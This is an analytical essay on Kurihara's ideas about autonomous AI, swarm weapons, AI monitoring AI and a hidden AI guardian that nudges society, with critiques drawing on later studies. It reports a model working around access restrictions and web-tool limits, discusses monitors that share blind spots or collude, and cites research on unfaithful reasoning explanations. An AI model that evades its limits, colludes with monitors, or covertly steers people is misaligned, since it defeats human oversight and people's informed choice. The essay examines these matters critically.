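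Hammond and colleagues tested one way in which small faults add up. They had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which might go unnoticed in a test of a single rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may lose less, but small losses would still compound over repeated rewrites.

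### Swarm weapons

Kurihara applies the flash-crash argument to weapons. He argues that even weapons with flawless programs could behave in ways no one expected when several are used at once, as they would be in a real operation. A military command might trust one such weapon on its own, especially if a person still pulled the trigger. He describes a video that the Chinese state-owned company China Electronics Technology Group showed in May 2018. In it, 119 drones gathered and scattered like a flock of birds, then split into two formations around a target. He contrasts them with American formations in which, according to press reports, a central computer controlled the drones remotely.

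Central control of drones is easier to understand, but it fails if the radio link does. Kurihara therefore thinks the better weapon system is one where drones carry their own AI and coordinate with each other, even though they are also more likely to do something unforeseen as a group. Traffic lights with no central controller have the same strength and weakness, but unexpected behaviour by armed drones could kill people. He calls it unthinkable that machines should take human lives and wants people to prevent it.

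In his 2020 slides, Kurihara classified weapons by how autonomous they are. He used the same classification in *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* (roughly, "AI robots crossing the line between science fiction and reality"), his 2025 slides for a talk to a Japanese society that studies security and trade.

| Type | How it works | Kurihara's example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| A | A person fires it and controls it directly | Pistol |
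| B | A person fires it, and most of the rest is automatic | Tomahawk missile |
| C | It follows programmed steps, including firing | "Roomba type", predictable but unable to handle the unforeseen |
| C′ | Like C, but it also picks among several programmed goals | Appears to have a will of its own |
| D, D′ | Several of type C or C′ work together | May do something unforeseen, as in a flash crash |
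| E | It receives a goal and decides its own actions | "Terminator type" |
| F | Several of type E work together | Beyond human control and unrealistic |
| G | It receives a very general goal and creates its own goals | Leads towards superintelligence |

In the same chart, AI that coexists with people is at level E. Kurihara thus wants a helpful machine at home to have the same ability he fears in a weapon, though the two differ in their goal and in who sets it.

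In the 2025 slides, Kurihara dates the scheme to 2019 and adds, with regret, that things have gone as he expected. He argues that they may go further because, if the other side lets AI decide, decisions have to be instant, and people are slower and make more mistakes. Strict rules also make a weapon less adaptable, so a military that cares only about results will end up delegating everything except very general orders. Kurihara says that such a system would have to explain itself to people, but he describes its end point as fully autonomous and distributed, which sounds very much like type F. If his account of competition is right, calling type F unrealistic is little reassurance, because armies could be driven to build weapons they know they cannot control.

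### AI that monitors AI

Kurihara does not think people can keep control by reading the code. No engineer understands every line of a modern operating system, he writes, and AI will be more complicated still. He considers having AI monitor AI the realistic solution, even though it leaves people less and less room to intervene. He also says that an autonomous AI must never rewrite its own goal, but he does not explain in the article how to prevent this.

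A monitor helps only if it notices what the monitored system gets wrong. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, adding a second that independently misses 10% would cut the share that slips past both to 1%, but a second that misses the same actions would leave it at 10%. Hammond and colleagues expect many AI agents to run on a few similar models, and so to share weaknesses and biases. They suggest using more varied models and watching for agents that fail in the same way. They also warn that AI systems meant to check one another could collude.

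Kurihara's argument about groups also applies to a monitor that can intervene, because the monitor is one more agent in the system and its interventions change what the others do. For example, a monitor that halts any program selling unusually fast might remove the last buyers from a falling market if those programs were also buying. Checking the monitor by itself would not reveal this, just as checking one trading program does not reveal a coming crash.

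Some safeguards don't require any person or machine to understand the programs they control. Hammond and colleagues propose compulsory pauses when a system's behaviour crosses set limits, and note that trading stopped briefly during the 2010 crash. Pauses are harder to use where stopping is itself dangerous, as it would be for drones in the air or for all the traffic lights in a city.

The ban on rewriting goals has a gap too, because autonomous AI by definition chooses its own sub-goals. A care robot with the goal of keeping an elderly man safe might decide to lock his front door, harming him without changing its original goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder behaviour of this kind by the company's model Claude, which worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee and used link-shortening services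 to get past limits on its web tool. The real-world impact was minimal, but the resourcefulness that Kurihara hopes for in autonomous AI also makes such limits hard to enforce.

### Language-model agents

When Kurihara wrote the article, he regarded existing AI as an extension of the pocket calculator, and he stated in his 2020 slides that autonomous AI did not yet exist. He expected it to come from something other than machine learning. Since then, developers have built agents around language models, which get most of their ability from training on data. Given a goal, such an agent divides the work into steps, tries something, checks the result and changes its approach if necessary.

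In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They found that the abilities needed for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A program that takes a goal, plans its own steps and changes its approach when a step fails meets most of Kurihara's test for autonomy.

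These agents support part of Kurihara's design claim, since they combine learned knowledge with responses made on the spot. But the learned model itself produces those responses, so the developers did not need a separate emergent mechanism like the activation network. Kurihara had thought one was necessary because learning could not cope with change.

By 2025 Kurihara's own views had changed considerably. In his slides from that year, he says that generative AI surpasses people in analysis, reasoning and judgement, and that people should generally use it for decisions because everyone around them will. He still has reservations about false output and hidden instructions that hijack a model. He lists unexpected behaviour in groups first among his technical worries, followed by how to stop an autonomous AI from changing its goal and where a machine that learns in order to win will end up.

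## Letting AI help decide for society

Kurihara concluded from road traffic that a system may have to restrict its drivers to reach its goals. In later essays he makes a similar argument about societies. He proposes that autonomous AI, which works out for itself how to reach a goal, could help people make the decisions they keep avoiding.

### From cells to societies

The argument rests on levels of organisation, which Kurihara calls scales. He writes that cells give rise to organs, organs to a body, bodies to a local community and communities to a society, though he admits this is a rough way to put it. He described these scales in *人と AIとの共生創発がもたらす Humanity2.0* ("Symbiotic Emergence between Humans and AI in Humanity 2.0"), a two-page essay that OMRON (2021), a Japanese maker of sensors and control equipment, published in the November issue of its technical journal. Kurihara was an outside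 director of Omron's research company at the time.

Kurihara thinks that barriers between the levels keep such systems stable in nature, and he suspects that the internet has broken through them. He does not define a barrier, but one plausible meaning is that the parts normally can't see the whole and so can't react to it. Shoppers who see news of a national toilet paper shortage may buy extra, and if enough of them do, they cause the shortage. But reacting to the whole can also steady it. Drivers who see a jam on a map can avoid it, and people who see infections rising can stay at home. Kurihara gives no way to tell harmful responses from helpful ones.

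### A manga made with AI

Kurihara uses the term "symbiotic emergence" for new abilities that arise when people live with AI. A user's skill limits what they can get from a tool, and he expects living with autonomous AI to remove that limit. His one example is TEZUKA2020, a project to make a new manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the creator of *Astro Boy*, who died in 1989. The result, *Phaedo*, appeared in the magazine *Morning* in February 2020.

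Staff at Tezuka's old company divided 130 of his single-episode stories into 13 phases each. A program trained on these data produced more than 100 plots, but only about 20% made sense as stories, according to *What is science, the future, and freedom?* (2020), an account by Kioxia, the chip maker that led the project. Macoto Tezka, the cartoonist's son, liked the program's odder ideas, such as a main character who could be a man, a woman or an animal depending on the scene.

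Kurihara later recalled that when the researchers took the plots to a production meeting, the professional creators immediately rejected the ones the researchers had found coherent and interesting, saying they were dull or that anyone could have thought of them. The creators praised plots that the researchers considered nonsense, and *Phaedo* grew out of one of these. Kurihara concluded that skilled creators can connect ideas too far apart for other people to connect, and that connecting more distant ideas produces fresher work.

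This is good anecdotal evidence that experts can use rough material that looks worthless to others. It is weaker evidence of symbiotic emergence, because the program supplied plots on request and people did the rest, which makes it tool-type AI by Kurihara's definition. If the creators valued the strange leaps, a program that randomly shuffled the phases of Tezuka's stories might have helped them just as much, but Kurihara doesn't report trying one.

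A Keio University magazine article calls the project a first step towards AI that lives with people and supports their creativity. Kioxia's *What potential did world's first manga created in collaboration by humans* (2020) adds that AI would need time to come close to human creativity, and quotes Kurihara as saying that "it was humans that created the new work". The creators' judgement made the output valuable, and they were free to discard nearly all of it. Kurihara's plan for society would give the AI's judgement a much larger role.

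### Why people may not choose what is best for society

He sets out the plan in *人と AI の共生がもたらす社会変容* ("How coexistence between people and AI will change society"), an essay in volume 8, number 1 of the communications ministry's journal. It starts from the premise that the best choice for individuals is almost never the best choice for society. For example, a surgeon who operates on a stomach has to kill some of its cells to save the patient. For society, his example is Tesla, whose cars have been in accidents while using its Autopilot driving system. He has heard that the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, has never officially apologised, on the grounds that Autopilot makes society safer. Waiting until the system was almost perfect would protect the people it might otherwise kill, but society would lose the benefit in the meantime.

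Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain roads and an automated system would kill 60. Ten of those 60 would have survived with human drivers. The system saves 40 lives overall, but the families of the ten have good reason to object. Kurihara's argument depends on the system being safer than human drivers, and he gives no figures for Autopilot.

Even if the system is safer, this is a doubtful example of a conflict between individuals' interests and society's. If the risk is spread evenly and no one knows in advance who will be in an accident, the system cuts each person's chance of dying by 40%, so everyone has a selfish reason to want it. The conflict is more serious if the danger moves from one group to another, such as from drivers to pedestrians, but then it is between people rather than between individuals and society.

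Kurihara also holds that the higher scale generally takes priority, because if the body dies, all of its cells die too. He adds that a society can't ignore its members, since it emerges from what they do, and that deciding how much weight to give them is hard. But unlike a cell cut by a surgeon, a person can lose something they care about. If society has no substance of its own, as Kurihara maintains, "the good of society" has to mean the good of other people, including those not yet born. A policy that sacrifices some people then needs a justification that the comparison with cells can't provide.

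The next premise is that people can now see the society they form, whereas ants cannot see their column or change their behaviour because of it. Kurihara thinks most people were once in a similar position to the ants, because only rulers had the information to see society as a whole. Rulers sacrificed individuals for stability, and if they went too far, discontent grew until the order collapsed and new rulers took over. The internet then let everyone see society, and social media let them disturb it, before anyone knew whether this was good for them. A television news programme may now discuss a war between states and then show what it has done to one person, which Kurihara thinks leaves viewers confused about whether to judge the war at the level of states or of individuals.

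He continues that political leaders are individuals too, and find it hard to adopt a policy that abandons many people, even if it would be right for society. They therefore favour individual gains, and society gets worse. He infers that humanity may be unable to solve problems such as global warming and war on its own. In his 2025 slides, he states more bluntly that people cannot cope by themselves, and wonders whether Japan can change without "black ships", the American warships that pushed it to open up in the 1850s.

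Leaders do sometimes impose burdens for a common benefit. Governments collect taxes, and under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Kurihara's premise is therefore more believable as a claim about what politicians tend to do than about what people can achieve. That weaker claim still gives people a reason to want AI's help, but much less reason to let AI make the decision.

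### An AI that people trust

Kurihara thinks AI should start by helping people with information. People evolved to deal with physical things, whose condition they can see. A green apple is probably sour, and a brown patch on it means rot. But a remark quoted out of context from a politician's speech gives no sign of what was left out. Kurihara imagines everyone having an AI partner that works with other people's AIs to select information, looking for variety and new ideas as well as what its owner likes. It would also offer help before its owner asked, which he calls *omotenashi*, the Japanese word for attentive hospitality.

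People trust a tool because it is accurate. Kurihara wants them to trust an autonomous AI because they are confident it is not exploiting them, even when it refuses a request. His example is a parent who won't buy a child a sweet drink in the park on a hot day. A tool-type AI would fetch the drink, and people would stop using a tool that refused.

Once people trusted an AI in this way, it could propose drastic measures for society without a politician's hesitation, while still taking individual interests into account. Kurihara prefers autonomous AI for this because the user of a tool might make it serve their own wishes. He expects people to accept the AI's advice only after following it has repeatedly turned out well, first on easy problems and then on harder ones. He argues that they would then be following the AI by choice rather than under compulsion.

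A run of successes is weaker evidence that an AI is reliable than it seems. An AI that fails 6% of the time has about a one in 22 chance of making 50 decisions without a failure. Success with easy problems is also weak evidence that the AI can handle hard ones. With climate policy, people may wait decades for the results and will never see what a different policy would have done. People would therefore have the least evidence of the AI's reliability on the problems for which Kurihara most wants its advice.

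Kurihara considers full transparency in AI unrealistic, because nobody can follow exactly how a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers works. He also thinks it would not be very useful even if someone could. He would rather AI explain its reasons in terms people understand. He cites a Japanese proverb in which wind brings profit to bucket makers through a long chain of causes, and he expects AI to get better at tracing such chains.

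An AI model's explanation of a decision may be clear but leave out what drove it, so it is not proof of how the model reached the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave AI models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, and the figures may not hold for newer ones.

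How much this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. Engineers can check an argument that a sea wall will hold without knowing why the AI proposed the wall. But the trust Kurihara describes is confidence that the AI isn't exploiting anyone, which requires people to know its real reasons. JIPDEC (2026), a Japanese foundation that works on digital policy, warns that AI agents can't always explain their decisions. It adds that when agents learn what users like and act before they notice, much as Kurihara's attentive host would, users lose track of what they have delegated.

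### Who sets the goal

Human will still shapes a decision made by autonomous AI, because a designer sets the goal. Suppose a policy would lower the well-being of 100 people by ten points each and raise that of 900 people by two points each. An AI that adds up gains and losses would recommend it, because the gains total 1,800 points and the losses 1,000. If the designer had told it to count losses double, it would reject the policy, because the losses would then count as 2,000. A more intelligent AI could estimate the points better, but somebody would still have to choose how to weigh them. Kurihara says that the AI should consider individual interests, but he does not say how much weight to give them. In his 2025 slides, he lists how to set an AI's goal as an open question.

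The number of AIs also matters. If each person's AI partner puts its owner first, conflicts between people will reappear among their machines, along with the unexpected group behaviour that Kurihara fears from trading programs. If a single AI looks after everyone, whoever sets its goal has enormous power. His essay includes both personal partners and a single guardian, but he doesn't explain how they would fit together.

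### The unseen Buddha

The guardian comes from *Journey to the West*, a classic Chinese novel. The Monkey King flies on a cloud to what he thinks is the end of the world, but the pillars he finds there are the Buddha's fingers, and he has never left the Buddha's hand. Kurihara thinks the story goes wrong only when the Buddha reveals himself. If the Buddha had stayed hidden, people could have lived as they wished while he kept the world stable by stepping in now and then. Kurihara wants AI to watch over people in this way and steer them with nudges, small prompts that change what people do while leaving them free to choose. It matters to him that the AI intervenes actively, whether or not people notice.

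This is hard to reconcile with the free choice he promised earlier. People can choose to follow advice only if they know they are getting it. Trust earned through repeated success requires them to know which decisions the AI influenced, and an AI that hides its existence can't explain itself. Kurihara openly accepts part of this drawback, writing that people might solve global problems but would only be imagining that the efforts were their own.

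Kurihara's Buddha never lets people know he is there. A milder version would avoid much of the problem. People could vote for a system of nudges without being told about each one, just as they accept tax inspections without knowing when an inspector will call. They would still need to know that the system existed, what its goal was and how to end it.

Kurihara describes propaganda and subliminal messages as misuses of such influence, but people who don't notice the influence can't tell whether someone is misusing it. Shinichi Nakama of the Human Renaissance Institute, another contributor to OMRON's 2021 issue, saw the danger more clearly. He thought people would need technology to help them change their values and behaviour, like the training wheels on a child's bicycle, but warned that such technology would be very close to mind control.

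The hidden guardian would also put people back in the position of Kurihara's ants, contributing to a pattern they can't see. That might restore the barrier he thinks the internet broke. But unlike an ant column, the guardian and its goal would be someone's design.

### Reliance and lost ability

At the end of the ministry essay, Kurihara writes that people will still need diversity, strong feelings, hardship and obstacles, because without them they would have no reason to move forward. They may also face painful decisions about what the AI proposes. He was already worried that children were losing the ability to connect ideas, and thought that giving them computers too early might make this worse.

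By 2026 this worry had become much more prominent. In *AI Ethics*, a note on a book he edited about whether people and AI can trust each other, Kurihara (2026) says that relying too much on AI means one's own thinking declines. He complains that Japan is accelerating the use of AI with little discussion of brakes in education. In *AI による人の変容と安全保障についての考察* (roughly, "thoughts on how AI changes people, and on security"), from May 2026, he notes that cars weakened people's legs and calculators their arithmetic, although people with machines could do more overall. He considers language models different because even summarising a document takes advanced thought. As people lose that ability, he argues, they need AI more and lose still more of the ability. He expects a small minority to create value with AI while most people become dependent on it to some degree.

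His most serious example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that analysed data on tens of thousands of people in Gaza and listed those it rated likely to belong to Hamas or other armed groups. Kurihara repeats reports that people checked every name at first. Because the lists were enormous and the system seemed reasonably accurate, users came to rely on it and stopped checking. This may have led to more civilian deaths from mistaken strikes on residential areas.

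If the reports are right, this is a problem for his earlier proposal that people should come to trust AI more as they see it succeed. In his account of Lavender, users stopped checking because the system seemed to succeed. If such a system is right about 90% of names, a person who checks ten will find about nine correct and may feel that checking is a waste of time, but a list of 10,000 names would contain 1,000 errors.

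There is some evidence that skills do fade. The Chinese news site 環球网 describes a medical study of doctors who had become used to AI help with bowel examinations. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 2026 white paper of Japan's communications ministry, 総務省, covers an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model from the start felt less ownership of their work than people who used a search engine or no tools. This finding does not show that they lost ability. The white paper also quotes Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan, who thinks people may become less able alone but more able overall when they work with AI.

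Yamaguchi's hope fits Kurihara's point about cars and calculators, and it may well be right for many kinds of work. But people deciding whether to accept an AI's proposal need some ability that doesn't come from the AI, and they may have fewer chances to develop it. Takehiro Oya points out in *AGI と社会と人類と* (roughly, "AGI, society and humanity"), published in the same journal issue as Kurihara's ministry essay, that people often learn by repeating simple tasks, and those are the tasks AI is likely to take over.

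In slides from April 2026, the Kyoto University philosopher Yasuo Deguchi suggested a different relationship, in which AI and human intelligence reveal each other's errors, as separate scientific methods can. Scientists in the nineteenth century measured the speed of light by both optical and electromagnetic methods and got different results. They came to accept that every method has some bias, so they needed several to reveal one another's errors. For example, if an AI's estimate is ten too high and a person's is six too low, the average is only two too high. If the person has come to copy the AI, the average is ten too high and there is no disagreement that might warn them of the error. Unnoticed nudges would have a similar effect, because they would move people's judgement towards the AI's.

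An AI partner could instead try to protect its owner's judgement. Like the parent in the park, it might refuse to summarise a report until its owner had read it. This would fit Kurihara's insistence on hardship and address some of his warnings. But he also says people abandon tools that refuse them, and a new AI partner would have to refuse requests before it had earned the trust that might make people tolerate refusals.
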